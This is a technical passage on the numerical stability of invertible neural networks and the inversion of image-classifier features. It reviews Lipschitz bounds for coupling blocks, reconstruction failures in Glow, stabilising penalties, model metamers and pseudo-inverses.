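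The table below gives upper bounds that Behrmann and colleagues derived or collected for the Lipschitz constants of common blocks, in slightly simplified notation. For the affine block, a is the scale, b = 1/a, and R and R* are the largest absolute values that the input and output entries can take.

| Block | Forward map | Bound on forward constant | Bound on inverse constant | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
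| Additive coupling | x₂ + t(x₁) | 1 + Lip(t) | 1 + Lip(t) | Everywhere |
| Affine coupling | a(x₁)x₂ + t(x₁) | max(1, max a) + R·Lip(a) + Lip(t) | max(1, max b) + (R* + max \|t\|)·Lip(b) + max b·Lip(t) | On a bounded region |
| Invertible residual | x + g(x), with Lip(g) < 1 | 1 + Lip(g) | 1/(1 − Lip(g)) | Everywhere |
| Fixed scaling of each feature | Dx, with D diagonal | Largest \|Dᵢᵢ\| | 1 / smallest \|Dᵢᵢ\| | Everywhere |
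| Learned channel mixing | Wx, with W invertible | Largest singular value of W | 1 / smallest singular value of W | Everywhere |

The additive block has a global Lipschitz bound because its Jacobian does not depend on x₂. The only entries that vary are the derivatives of t, which are bounded whenever Lip(t) is finite. In the affine block, x₂ is multiplied by a factor a that depends on x₁, so the derivative of the output with respect to x₁ includes x₂ times the derivative of a. If x₂ can be arbitrarily large, so can this derivative. The same argument applies to the inverse.

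For example, suppose the scale is 0.75 + 0.25 sin x₁, which stays between 0.5 and 1, and the shift is zero. The input (0, 1000) then has the output (0, 750). If an error changes the first output coordinate from 0 to 0.01, the inverse divides 750 by 0.7525 and returns 996.7 instead of 1000. This magnifies the error more than 300 times. For the input (0, 10,000), the same error would be magnified more than 3,000 times.

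A global bound can still be too large to be useful. An additive block whose shift has slope 10 stretches one direction about tenfold and shrinks another by the same factor. Bounds multiply when blocks are stacked, so 48 blocks with a bound of 2 each have a joint bound of about 3 × 10¹⁴. Behrmann and colleagues recommend using such bounds to compare designs, not to predict errors. In their experiments, even additive models developed exploding inverses when trained only to fool a second network that classifies images as real or generated. They suspect that a feature-scaling layer contributed.

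### Tests on generative models

Some of the clearest failures occurred in Glow, a normalising flow that uses affine coupling and learned channel mixing. Behrmann and colleagues compared it with Residual Flow, a flow that uses invertible residual blocks. Both were trained on CIFAR-10, and both are generative models, not classifiers. The researchers ran images through each model and back, using 10,000 from each dataset that the models had not been trained on. These datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Rademacher noise, in which each value takes one of two levels.

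| Images | Glow, infinite errors | Glow, mean error of the rest | Residual Flow, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | – | 0.017 |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | – | 0.0072 |
| Rademacher noise | 100% | – | 0.0019 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |

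Residual Flow had no infinite errors on any dataset, but its mean error on CIFAR-10 was about 460 times Glow's, probably because it computes its inverse by iteration and stops before full convergence. Glow, which has an exact formula for inverting each coupling block, was also far more accurate on SVHN. On textures, places and Tiny ImageNet, Glow's mean error was larger than Residual Flow's, even with Glow's infinite errors left out.

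Researchers have used the likelihoods of normalising flows to detect unfamiliar images. Behrmann and colleagues argue that Glow's likelihoods are meaningless on images it cannot invert, since the likelihood formula assumes an invertible map. A failed reconstruction means that the program no longer behaves like the invertible function in the formula, but it does not prove that a particular likelihood is wrong, because the calculation uses only the forward pass.

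Failures also occurred closer to the training data. An affine model trained on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, produced some samples with undefined pixels. To look for failures among valid training inputs, Behrmann and colleagues started from a CelebA photograph and searched for the nearby image with the largest reconstruction error, changing each value by at most half a step on a 32-level brightness scale. Flows add random noise of this size to every training image, so the altered image was as valid an input as the original. After 200 gradient steps, the search found an image that looked the same as the original but that the affine model could not reconstruct.

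The same search failed to break a Residual Flow. Some error appeared, but it disappeared when the inverse ran for more rounds. The comparison was not quite fair, because memory limits restricted the search to a five-round version of the Residual Flow's inverse, while it could use the affine model's full inverse.

### Why a classification loss does not protect the inverse

The training loss of a normalising flow gives the inverse some protection. It rewards a large value of

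log |det J(x)| = log σ₁(x) + … + log σ_d(x),

where σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values of the Jacobian. The slope of log σ is 1/σ, so the loss pushes a singular value of 0.001 upwards a thousand times as strongly as a singular value of 1. A second term penalises features far from zero, which discourages very large singular values. Both effects operate only at the training images, which may be why Glow inverts CIFAR-10 photographs but not textures.

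The usual classification loss depends on the features only through the class scores. The network can shrink a direction that the head ignores without changing the loss, and shrinking a direction that interferes with the decision may reduce the loss. Improving classification can therefore make the inverse less stable.

In a small regression experiment, Behrmann and colleagues trained an affine network to map points in the plane to targets that lie almost exactly on a line. To fit the targets, the network had to compress the plane almost onto a line, and its inverse mapped some points far outside the original data. Adding the flow loss with a weight of only 10⁻⁸ reduced the reconstruction error by more than four orders of magnitude and the condition number by six, while the regression error remained low.

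Recent generative models not trained by likelihood can have the same problem. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) describes an image generator that is exactly invertible in theory but can lose invertibility numerically. The paper attributes this to the generator's regression loss and the way it represents the denoised image.

### Ways to stabilise the inverse

The simplest change is to restrict the scale of an affine block to between 0.5 and 1. The usual sigmoid allows any scale between 0 and 1, so the reciprocal of the scale can be arbitrarily large. With a scale of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the repeated block in the earlier example would preserve its input for about 25 blocks instead of eight. The restriction did not worsen the fit on CIFAR-10, where the restricted flow scored 3.50 bits per dimension on test images, compared with 3.51 for the ordinary affine flow and 3.55 for an additive one. It also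 prevented the instability that the ordinary affine flow showed on its own samples. But it provides no global bound, and the search near CelebA photographs made the restricted model's inverse fail too.

Spectral normalisation, which limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, gives a global bound for additive and residual blocks because it controls Lip(t) and Lip(g). It gives no global bound for affine blocks, because their slopes also depend on the size of the input.

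A finite-difference penalty works with any of these blocks. At each training image x with features z, it moves the input a short distance ε in a random direction v and the features in a random direction w, and adds a multiple of

‖F(x + εv) − F(x)‖/ε + ‖F⁻¹(z + εw) − F⁻¹(z)‖/ε

to the loss. The first term discourages steep slopes in the forward direction and the second in the inverse. Behrmann and colleagues set ε to 0.1, since subtracting nearly identical numbers would lose too many digits. An exact derivative would avoid the approximation, but training on it requires differentiating twice, which is hard to combine with memory-saving training.

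The penalty responds to an exploding inverse even though random directions seldom coincide with the worst one, because the explosion is so large. With 3,072 features, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/55 along the weakest direction. If the smallest singular value is 10⁻¹², the inverse still moves the recovered input about twenty billion times as far as the features. If that value is 0.05, the weak direction contributes less than an ordinary direction, so the penalty has little effect on it.

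Another option is to add the normalising-flow loss with a small weight. This takes almost no extra computation for coupling networks, because the forward pass already gives the Jacobian determinant. Like the finite-difference penalty, the loss acts only around the training images. In their earlier work on i-ResNets, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) rejected a similarly local penalty on the Jacobian because it could not guarantee that each residual block would be invertible everywhere.

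Changing the arithmetic can also prevent numerical failure. *Normalizing Flow Maps* adds noise to the training images, reduces it to zero over the course of training, and runs the finished model in double precision. Together, these steps made a CIFAR-10 model numerically invertible again. For additive blocks, fixed-point arithmetic can make the reconstruction exact, however unstable the inverse is. If the shift is always a multiple of the same small unit, adding and then subtracting it causes no rounding. Neither double precision nor fixed-point arithmetic makes the inverse more stable, so an edit to the features may still produce a very different image.

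### Results for CIFAR-10 classifiers

To test the two penalties on classifiers, Behrmann and colleagues trained networks with 48 coupling blocks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Between blocks, the networks either shuffled the channels in a fixed order or mixed them with a learned matrix. In the table, "FD" is the finite-difference penalty and "flow" is the small normalising-flow loss.

| Coupling | Channels | Penalty | Test accuracy | Reconstruction error | Condition number | Smallest singular value | Largest singular value |
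|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Shuffled | None | 88.35% | 1.1e-4 | 2.1e3 | 2.9e-2 | 60 |
| Additive | Shuffled | FD | 88.49% | 5.4e-5 | 7.0e2 | 5.3e-2 | 37 |
| Additive | Shuffled | Flow | 88.49% | 2.2e-5 | 1.1e3 | 3.0e-2 | 33 |
| Additive | Mixed | None | 89.73% | 4.3e-2 | 7.2e4 | 6.1e-2 | 4,400 |
| Additive | Mixed | FD | 89.71% | 1.1e-3 | 3.0e2 | 8.7e-2 | 26 |
| Additive | Mixed | Flow | 89.52% | 9.9e-4 | 1.7e3 | 3.9e-2 | 66 |
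| Affine | Shuffled | None | 87.64% | Undefined | 9.9e13 | 1.7e-12 | 160 |
| Affine | Shuffled | FD | 88.14% | 3.1e-5 | 1.2e2 | 1.1e-1 | 13 |
| Affine | Shuffled | Flow | 88.31% | 2.8e-5 | 8.5e2 | 3.7e-2 | 32 |
| Affine | Mixed | None | 89.07% | Infinite | 8.6e14 | 1.9e-12 | 1,700 |
| Affine | Mixed | FD | 89.47% | 9.6e-4 | 1.6e2 | 9.6e-2 | 15 |
| Affine | Mixed | Flow | 89.71% | 1.3e-3 | 2.2e3 | 3.5e-2 | 77 |

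Without a penalty, both affine classifiers became numerically non-invertible, although their accuracy was close to that of the additive classifiers. With the finite-difference penalty, the mixed affine network reached 89.47% accuracy with a reconstruction error of 0.00096. Its gain of 0.4 percentage points (40 test images) over the unpenalised network is too small to establish that the penalty improves accuracy, but the result suggests that such a network can have a stable inverse without losing accuracy.

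The smallest singular values of the two failed networks are less precise than they look. For the mixed network, even double precision could not distinguish singular values below about 10⁻⁹ from zero by the usual threshold, so the computed value of 1.9 × 10⁻¹² shows only that the true value was too small to measure.

The mixed additive network shows why the forward direction also matters. Without a penalty, its inverse magnified errors at most 16-fold at the measured point, but its reconstruction error was 0.043, hundreds of times that of the shuffled version. The network's largest singular value was 4,400, which probably made some features, and therefore their rounding errors, very large. The finite-difference penalty reduced this value to 26 and the reconstruction error to 0.0011, although the inverse's maximum magnification fell only from 16-fold to 11-fold. Behrmann and colleagues also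 found that penalising only the inverse direction was less reliable across architectures.

The strength of the penalty needs tuning. For the mixed affine network, a finite-difference weight of 0.0001 worked, half that was too weak to stabilise the inverse, and ten times as much lowered the accuracy to 88.24%. The flow loss was riskier, since raising its weight from 0.00001 to 0.001 reduced the accuracy from 89.71% to 83.28%.

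Behrmann and colleagues write that larger weights gave smaller condition numbers for both penalties, but their own results for the flow loss contradict this. In the mixed affine network, the same increase in weight raised the condition number from 2,200 to 10,000. This may be because the flow loss trains the network to turn images into a bell curve equally wide in all directions. Natural images vary very little in some directions, so the network has to stretch those directions a great deal.

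Applying the finite-difference penalty at every step made training take 3.04 times as long. Applying it at every tenth step stabilised the network about as well and took 1.26 times as long as ordinary training, or 355 seconds per epoch instead of 281. These timings come from additive networks because the memory-saving method could not train affine networks without the penalty.

Memory-saving training failed because it relies on the inverse to recompute intermediate features. Behrmann and colleagues compared its gradients with the true gradients on 40 batches of training images. In the affine network without a penalty, the angle between the two grew rapidly early in training and then became undefined. With either penalty, the angle stayed small.

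### What stability costs in expressive power

Limiting the inverse's Lipschitz constant also limits what a network can represent. Suppose that half the data lie between −2 and −1 and the other half between 1 and 2, and that a flow generates them from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The inverse has to cross an empty gap of width 2. If its Lipschitz constant is M, the crossing takes up an interval of width at least 2/M near the middle of the normal distribution, which contains a probability of about 0.8/M. Some generated points therefore fall in the gap for any finite M. The share is about 8% when M = 10 and about 0.8% when M = 100.

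Schönlieb and Iske (2026) prove in *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* that this kind of error can be made arbitrarily small if the constants are allowed to grow. Their argument uses a diffusion process, which gradually adds noise to the data until they follow a bell curve. A differential equation can move points so that their distribution changes in the same way. If the slope of the log-density changes at a bounded rate from point to point, the equation gives a bi-Lipschitz map between any two times.

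For data in a bounded region, this condition holds as soon as some noise has been added, but the limit can grow without bound as the starting noise shrinks to zero. Starting with less noise therefore approximates the data better but may make the map less stable. To cover any probability density, Schönlieb and Iske first replace it with a smooth density as close to it as required. They conclude that the known failures of bi-Lipschitz flows come from fixing the constants in advance, not from the bi-Lipschitz property itself.

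The proof shows that suitable maps exist, but it does not guarantee that a given architecture can represent them or that training will find them. Floating-point arithmetic also limits how large the Lipschitz constants can be. In single precision, an inverse with a constant of ten million can turn a rounding error into an error as large as the input.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant of the inverse can reduce a network's performance. Arndt and Nickel (2024), in *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems*, trained i-ResNets whose inverses remove blur from greyscale photographs, with this constant limited to 20, 100 or 1,000. Looser limits gave better restorations at every noise level they tried. With the loosest limit, the network performed about as well as U-Net, a standard image-processing network, but worse than an unrestricted ResNet of similar design. Training took six to seven days,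 compared with two hours for the U-Net and 15 hours for the unrestricted ResNet, because each training step had to compute the inverse by iteration.

The design spreads the instability over many blocks. A single residual block would need a correction with Lipschitz constant 0.999 to raise the bound on the inverse's Lipschitz constant to 1,000, and a small numerical error could push the correction's constant past 1, where invertibility is no longer guaranteed. Twelve blocks with a constant of about 0.438 each reach the same overall bound with a much larger safety margin, and each block needs fewer iterations to invert.

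Stability constraints limit which functions a network can fit, but part of this limitation comes from loose bounds rather than from stability itself. Spectral normalisation limits the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is usually larger than the network's true constant. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) shows that a spectrally normalised network could fit y = 50x only when the permitted constant was about 100, twice what the function needs. The paper's own network, which sets the constants of the whole map directly, could fit the function with a permitted constant of 50.

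*Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) builds networks by alternating layers that have known limits on how much they stretch and shrink distances with orthogonal layers, which preserve all distances. The orthogonal layers make the network more expressive without loosening the limits. For example, if five layers of the first kind each change distances by a factor between 0.8 and 1.25, the whole network changes them by a factor between about 0.33 and 3.05, however many orthogonal layers lie between them. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to build orthogonal layers. One of these, the Cayley transform, turns any matrix B with Bᵀ = −B into the orthogonal matrix (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹, although it cannot produce every orthogonal matrix.

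Some designs let the user choose the balance between flexibility and stability. *Design of Restricted Normalizing Flow towards Arbitrary Stochastic Policy with Computational Efficiency* (2024) builds its flow from curve segments and keeps the average slope of each segment between 1 − τ and 1/(1 − τ), where τ is a setting between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 allows average slopes from 0.5 to 2, and values closer to 1 make the flow more flexible but less stable.

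The limit may reduce performance less for classifiers, since they do not have to reproduce the data distribution. In the i-ResNet experiments on small images, a loose limit barely reduced accuracy, but a strict one reduced it noticeably more.

### A checking routine

The failures described here did not show up in the training loss or the accuracy, so engineers have to test for them separately.

1. **Invert every kind of data the application will use.** For memory-saving training, the training images are enough. Other applications also require test images, images from unrelated datasets, pure noise and any feature vectors that users will edit or sample.
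2. **Count failures separately.** Report the share of infinite or undefined results, then the median and maximum error of the rest. A single infinite value makes the mean useless, and leaving it out hides the failure.
3. **Search for bad cases.** Starting from a few ordinary images, use gradient steps to find small changes that increase the reconstruction error. Random samples can miss failures that lie very close to a training image.
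4. **Repeat the test in double precision.** First run it in the precision that the application will use. Double precision makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, so if the reconstruction error falls dramatically, rounding was the cause. If it hardly changes, look for a programming error or an iterative inverse that stops too early, and double the number of rounds.
5. **Disturb the features.** Add an error of known size before inverting and divide the change in the recovered input by it. This tests stability directly.
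6. **Log the same quantities throughout training.** On a fixed set of images, record the reconstruction error, the largest feature and the smallest and largest singular values of the Jacobian. With memory-saving training, also record the angle between the recomputed and true gradients on a few batches.

If the smallest singular value falls by several orders of magnitude, that is a reason to add the finite-difference penalty or increase its weight. If the largest singular value grows instead, penalising the inverse alone is unlikely to be enough, and the forward term is needed too.

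## Reconstructing inputs and finding what a classifier ignores

It is easier to judge what a classifier's features contain by turning them back into a picture than by reading the numbers, but some of the picture may come from the reconstruction method.

| Method | What the features determine | What the method adds | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an image with matching features | The features of the result, up to a remaining error | Smoothness, and a choice among the images that match | Hundreds of gradient steps |
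| Train a decoder | Whatever natural images with these features have in common | Colours and textures typical of its training images | One run of the decoder |
| Run an invertible body backwards | The whole image | Nothing except numerical error | One run of the inverse |

### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent. In simplified form, they minimise

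‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x),

where Φ(x) is the feature vector of the image x, Φ₀ is the target and λ is a weight. R is the prior, a penalty on images that look unnatural. One part of it penalises extreme pixel values, and another adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images.

They applied the method to every layer of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, using 100 validation images. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers look like photographs that become blurrier with depth. The last layers are fully connected, so each neuron draws on the whole image. Reconstructions from these layers contain recognisable parts in the wrong places. For example, a photograph of a flamingo produced several flamingos of different sizes. Each new starting point gives a different picture, but all of these pictures have nearly the same features in the network.

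The reported errors measure the mismatch between features, not between images. The error was lowest at the last layer, at 8.5% of the typical distance between the features of two images, although this layer gave some of the least faithful pictures. A thousand scores constrain the image less than tens of thousands of features do, which makes them easier to match. With a prior a hundred times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%, but the images hardly resembled photographs, which shows that much of the natural appearance of the other reconstructions came from the prior.

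### Training a decoder

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a separate decoder network for each AlexNet layer to predict the image from that layer's features. Training minimised the squared error in the pixels. The best possible decoder under this loss returns the average of all natural images that have the given features, weighted by how common each image is. If the features fit a red car and a blue car equally well, this decoder outputs a purple car. Blur and muddy colours therefore indicate details that the features do not determine.

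The average of inputs that share the same features may not have those features itself. For a single ReLU layer it does, because the preimage is convex, but the preimage under a deep network may not be convex.

To see how much information a decoder can add, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders to produce colour pictures from hand-designed edge features of greyscale images. The features contained no colour, but the decoders often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly. They left some people grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour. A correct colour in a reconstruction therefore does not prove that the features encode it.

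For AlexNet, the decoder recovered colours and the rough position of large objects even from the 1,000 class scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the same deep layers lost both. The results are compatible because the two methods choose differently among the images that match a layer's output. Images with different colours may fit the same scores, but the natural images among them may mostly share one colour.

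Dosovitskiy and Brox also retrained AlexNet's layers together with the decoder, so that the features were trained only for reconstruction. Images could then be reconstructed almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Much of the information loss at that layer in the original network therefore came from training it to classify, and the number of features was not the main limit.

Later decoders produce sharper pictures. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) compares features as well as pixels during training and also finds rich image information in the class probabilities. It notes that any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry prediction can satisfy a loss that rewards natural appearance, so sharpness is weak evidence that a detail was in the original image.

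### Running an invertible body backwards

i-RevNet needs neither a prior nor a decoder. Jacobsen and colleagues found that it reconstructs random noise almost as accurately as photographs, with an average relative error of 5 × 10⁻⁶ over 10,000 noise images. A smoothness prior would have blurred the noise, so this result confirms that the inverse does not depend on what photographs usually look like.

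They also used the inverse to explore the space between images. They took the features z₀ and z₁ of two images, formed the mixtures

(1 − t)z₀ + tz₁

for values of t between 0 and 1, and ran each mixture backwards. The resulting pictures were noisy but mostly recognisable, and they were not simple blends of the two originals. Some changes, such as rotation in depth, seemed to follow a straight line in feature space.

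Dosovitskiy and Brox ran the same experiment with their decoders. Mixing features from AlexNet's last convolutional layer gave an overlay of the two images, while mixing features from the next layer gave a smooth transition between them. The smooth transition looks better than i-RevNet's noisy sequence, partly because the decoder had learned to produce only natural images. It returned fairly realistic pictures even for random feature vectors from the fully connected layers. In the bijective i-RevNet, each mixture is the exact feature vector of the picture shown, so the noise is evidence that the straight path passes through images unlike photographs. This evidence comes from selected examples from one 2018 network.

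### Information that the head does not use

An exact reconstruction proves that the features contain the information in the image, but not that the head uses it. For example, a body that left the image unchanged would allow a perfect reconstruction no matter what the head did.

Classification needs only a small part of what i-RevNet preserves. Jacobsen and colleagues averaged the final features over the image grid, as the network's classification head does, and kept only the directions in which the averages varied most. They then trained simple classifiers on those directions to tell 100 ImageNet classes apart. Accuracy fell noticeably only when about 200 directions or fewer remained.

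Even the class scores contain information that does not affect the decision, which depends only on which score is largest. Dosovitskiy and Brox set AlexNet's five largest scores to zero and found that the decoder could still reconstruct the image from the rest. Keeping only the five largest gave a much poorer reconstruction, so most of the recoverable information was in the smaller scores.

With an invertible body, we can test directly which content the scores leave open. Suppose the head multiplies the features by a matrix W with independent rows. The matrix

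P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

extracts the part of a feature vector that affects the scores. The test has four steps:

1. Run two images a and b through the body to obtain the features z_a and z_b.
2. Form z = Pz_a + (I − P)z_b. Its scores are those of a, since WP = W and W(I − P) = 0.
3. Run z backwards to obtain an image.
4. Run that image forwards to check the scores, and ask a person what it shows.

If the image shows the object in b, the scores of a do not determine which object it shows. The forward run in step 4 is needed because rounding errors in an unstable inverse can change the scores. For a head with further nonlinear steps, such as i-RevNet's, we can hold the input to the final ReLU fixed instead.

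### Different images with the same scores

Jacobsen and colleagues simplified this test in their work on excessive invariance. They built a classifier, the fully invertible RevNet, that has no separate matrix W. A fixed set of the body's outputs serves as the class scores, and the head ignores the rest. The inverse can therefore combine the scores of one image with the remaining outputs of another. The classifier's top-1 error on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to the 30.4% of an 18-layer ResNet but clearly worse than the 24.7% of a 50-layer one.

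Each combined image looked like the image that supplied the remaining features, not the one that supplied the scores. Jacobsen and colleagues could therefore attach almost any content to any set of scores, with both MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs. The combined images were close to natural ones, although some had coloured artefacts. They would follow the distribution of real images only if the scores and the remaining features were statistically independent, so the test does not measure how often real photographs with different content share the same scores.

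The problem also occurs in networks that are not invertible. Jacobsen and colleagues took an ordinary ResNet with about 150 layers and used gradient descent to change images so that their 1,000 scores moved toward those of a different image. After 3,000 steps, the scores approximately matched, but the images still showed different things. The invertible network gives an exact match in a single backward run.

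A synthetic problem shows how a classifier can have this fault and still pass every ordinary test. Points lie on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, and the task is to identify the sphere. A classifier could ignore the last coordinate and check whether the length of the other 99 exceeds 5.5. It would misclassify a random point on the outer sphere only if the last coordinate were larger than about 8.35 in absolute value, which almost never happens because the length is spread over 100 coordinates. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that such a classifier can reach perfect accuracy. Yet changing only the last coordinate can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's decision.

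Information can also disappear long before the head. In an MNIST example from Behrmann and colleagues (2018), a "3" and altered versions of it that resemble a "6" and a "4" have identical first-layer features, so no new head could separate them. In a fully invertible RevNet, a different head could still separate two images that the original head scores equally. One can distinguish the two cases in practice by training a second classifier on the features that the first one ignores.

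Jacobsen and colleagues tested a fully invertible RevNet trained on MNIST. Classifying digits by the network's class scores gave an error of 0.39%, while a second classifier that used only the remaining features had an error of 0.34%. The network had therefore encoded the digit twice, and inverting it could produce an image of a digit that contradicted the scores.

### Training the scores to capture more

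They blame the usual loss, cross-entropy, which rewards scores that predict the class but gives no reason to use every feature that reveals it. Their remedy starts from an identity in information theory. Let I(y; x) be the number of bits that the image x provides about the class y. An invertible body preserves this information and divides it between the scores z_s and the remaining features z_n:

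I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n).

The last term is the information that the scores add for someone who already knows z_n. If z_n provides no information about the class, the first term on the right is zero and the scores must provide all the information about the class. This argument requires invertibility, since an ordinary network could also make the first term zero by discarding the information.

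To reduce the first term, they train a second classifier to predict the class from z_n, and train the body to make it fail. With CE for cross-entropy, the loss is

CE(class, scores) − CE(class, second classifier's prediction).

The body minimises this loss and the second classifier maximises it. Another term makes the remaining features follow a simple distribution, which stabilises training.

Jacobsen and colleagues tested the new loss on MNIST and on two altered versions with a misleading clue. In one version, each training image had one extra pixel whose position identified the digit, and the test images lacked this pixel. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture in the training images but a random type in the test images. The table gives the percentage of test images misclassified.

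| Test images | ResNet, usual loss | Fully invertible RevNet, usual loss | Fully invertible RevNet, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNIST | – | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Extra pixel removed | 73.80 | 57.09 | 34.73 |
| Textures shuffled | 87.83 | 73.71 | 59.99 |

The reported gain of up to 38 percentage points is relative to a ResNet. The gain over the same architecture with the usual loss is about 22 points for the pixel and 14 for the textures. The new loss clearly helps, but more than a third of the answers are still wrong when one pixel is missing.

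On ordinary MNIST, blending the remaining features of one digit into another now changed the style of the digit but not its identity. The second classifier's error rose from 0.34% to 27.7%, which Jacobsen and colleagues take as a sign that the remaining features contain little class information. But random guessing would give an error of about 90%. Fano's inequality, which links error rates to information, implies that with an error of 27.7%, these features still provide at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit.

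Their theorem about changed test data assumes that this information is exactly zero, that the change does not make z_n more informative, and that z_n does not make the scores more informative about the class. The proof then shows that the scores contain all the class information left in the changed images. The theorem as stated is that the scores contain all the information in the original images. This cannot be right in general, since replacing every image with a blank one would satisfy the assumptions.

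All the results for the new loss come from MNIST digits, so they do not establish that it would work on photographs.

### Reconstructions from adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training reduces a different fault, excessive sensitivity. At each step it finds the small change to a training image that raises the classifier's loss most, and trains on the altered image. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared 50-layer ResNets trained this way with ordinary ones, on ImageNet and a simplified version of it.

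One experiment started from a photograph and changed it until its features before the final layer matched those of a second, target photograph. The result usually still looked like the starting photograph when the network was an ordinary one, but resembled the target when the network was adversarially trained, even though the search used no prior on natural images. The adversarially trained network also gave recognizable reconstructions of targets from classes absent from the training data, and mixing the features of two images produced plausible intermediate pictures.

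A second test limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. A small change to the image was enough to bring the ordinary network's features close to the target, but the adversarially trained network's features came close only when the limit was far larger than the changes used in training. This is stronger evidence than the example pictures because it doesn't depend on how someone judges an image.

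A likely explanation for this result is that adversarial training mainly removes the network's response to faint noise patterns, so the search has to change visible content to match the features. Making a map less sensitive can also make its inverse less stable, but a classifier that has to remain accurate cannot reduce its response to everything equally. The network still compresses the image, and its features are only approximately invertible. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy somewhat.

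Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) found in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* that a simple decoder reconstructs images better from adversarially robust features than from ordinary ones.

### Tests with people

Whether two images show the same thing is for human observers to judge, and Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) systematically asked them in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. A model metamer is an image or sound that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at a chosen stage of a network.

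Each metamer began as white noise and was adjusted until the network's activations matched those for the original input. It counted as successful only if three measures of similarity between the two sets of activations were far above those for random pairs of natural inputs, and if the network assigned it to the same class as the original. People then sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

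In the experiments, 22 participants viewed metamers from five standard vision models trained on ImageNet, and 21 viewed metamers from five trained on larger datasets. People recognised most metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Recognition declined in the same way for metamers from two networks trained to recognise spoken words.

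Changes to training or architecture made metamers easier for people to recognise, but in every model tested, metamers from late layers remained much harder to recognise than natural inputs. Resistance to adversarial examples did not reliably predict how recognisable a model's metamers were, so the two properties need separate tests. Whether other models could recognise the metamers was a better predictor. This suggests that some of what each network ignores is specific to that network and not required by the task.

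The metamers differ from the combined images of Jacobsen and colleagues, in which people see a clear object of the wrong class. The search began with noise and used no prior, so it shows that a network treats some unrecognisable images like photographs, but not how often the network confuses two photographs. The results cover models available by 2023. *MAME* uses human feedback during the search for metamers.

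### Pseudo-inverses

When many inputs produce the same output, a pseudo-inverse selects one by a fixed rule. For a linear map, the standard choice is the shortest input. If f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ and the output is 4, the pseudo-inverse returns (2, 2). Back-projection changes an existing input as little as possible to give it a desired output. To give (5, 1) the output 4, it subtracts 1 from both coordinates and returns (4, 0).

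Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, extend both operations to nonlinear networks. Their block resembles affine coupling, except that it discards the part that coupling would keep. It splits the input into x₀ and x₁ and outputs only

y = x₀ · s(x₁) + t(x₁),

where s is always positive. To go back, a third subnetwork r guesses the missing part as x₁ = r(y), and the block solves for x₀ = (y − t(x₁)) / s(x₁). Running the result forwards returns exactly y, however bad the guess. The pseudo-inverse is therefore a right inverse, which guarantees the output but does not recover the original input.

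Take s = 1 and t(x₁) = x₁², so that y = x₀ + x₁². The inputs (3, 2), (6, 1) and (7, 0) all give 7. Ehrlich and colleagues select the input that minimizes the length of the output together with the discarded part. For a single block, this happens when x₁ = 0, so they select (7, 0). An earlier definition by Gofer and Gilboa selects the shortest input, but here two inputs tie for shortest, at about (0.5, 2.55) and (0.5, −2.55). If the original input was (3, 2), neither definition recovers it.

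Back-projection in this block keeps x₁ and solves for a new x₀. To change the output of (3, 2) from 7 to 10, it returns (6, 2). This reverses the test for ignored content, which keeps the scores and changes everything else. Back-projection can also construct counterfactuals. In a network of several blocks, r has to learn which discarded values to use. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced r with a constant, the outputs remained consistent but image generation failed on all four inputs shown.

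Back-projection can produce images from class scores alone when a diffusion model supplies a prior on natural images. The diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many steps, and at each step back-projection moves the image towards the target scores. In a test on 6,000 portraits, the target was a list of 40 scores for attributes such as glasses or hats. An independent classifier's predictions matched the target on 87.9% of the attributes, compared with 73.0 to 83.7% for a method that follows the gradient of the network being inverted. Many of the attributes are rare, so a typical face would already match a good part of the list. The inverted network's own predictions matched on 92.5%, short of 100% because the diffusion model alters the image after each correction.

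On ImageNet the comparison is less clear. The images from back-projection were closer to real photographs by a standard measure, but an independent classifier's top five classes overlapped with the target's by only 49%, compared with up to 71.6% for the gradient method. Ehrlich and colleagues attribute the gap in overlap to adversarial patterns in the gradient method's images, but those patterns would have had to fool the independent classifier, which they weren't designed for.

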